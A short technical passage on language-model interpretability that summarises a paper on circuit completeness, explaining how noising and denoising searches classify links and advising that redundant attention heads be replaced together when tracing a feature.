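*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies links by whether noising, denoising or both find them. A link that only noising finds belongs to a group whose members are all needed. A link that only denoising finds belongs to a group where any one member is enough. If both find it, the inputs add up. The two searches have to be equally sensitive, or the method will put additive links in the wrong group. The paper also confirms that gradient estimates from the original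 prompt entirely miss links where any one is enough. Searches that remove links one after another do a little better, because after one of two such links is removed, the other becomes necessary and the search keeps it.

When tracing a single feature, it is often practical to replace suspected substitutes together. If two heads both carry the year to the citation feature, replacing either one alone might have no effect, while replacing both switches the feature off. Twenty candidate heads form only 190 pairs, but over a million groups of any size. The trace can help identify which heads may carry similar information and should be replaced together.
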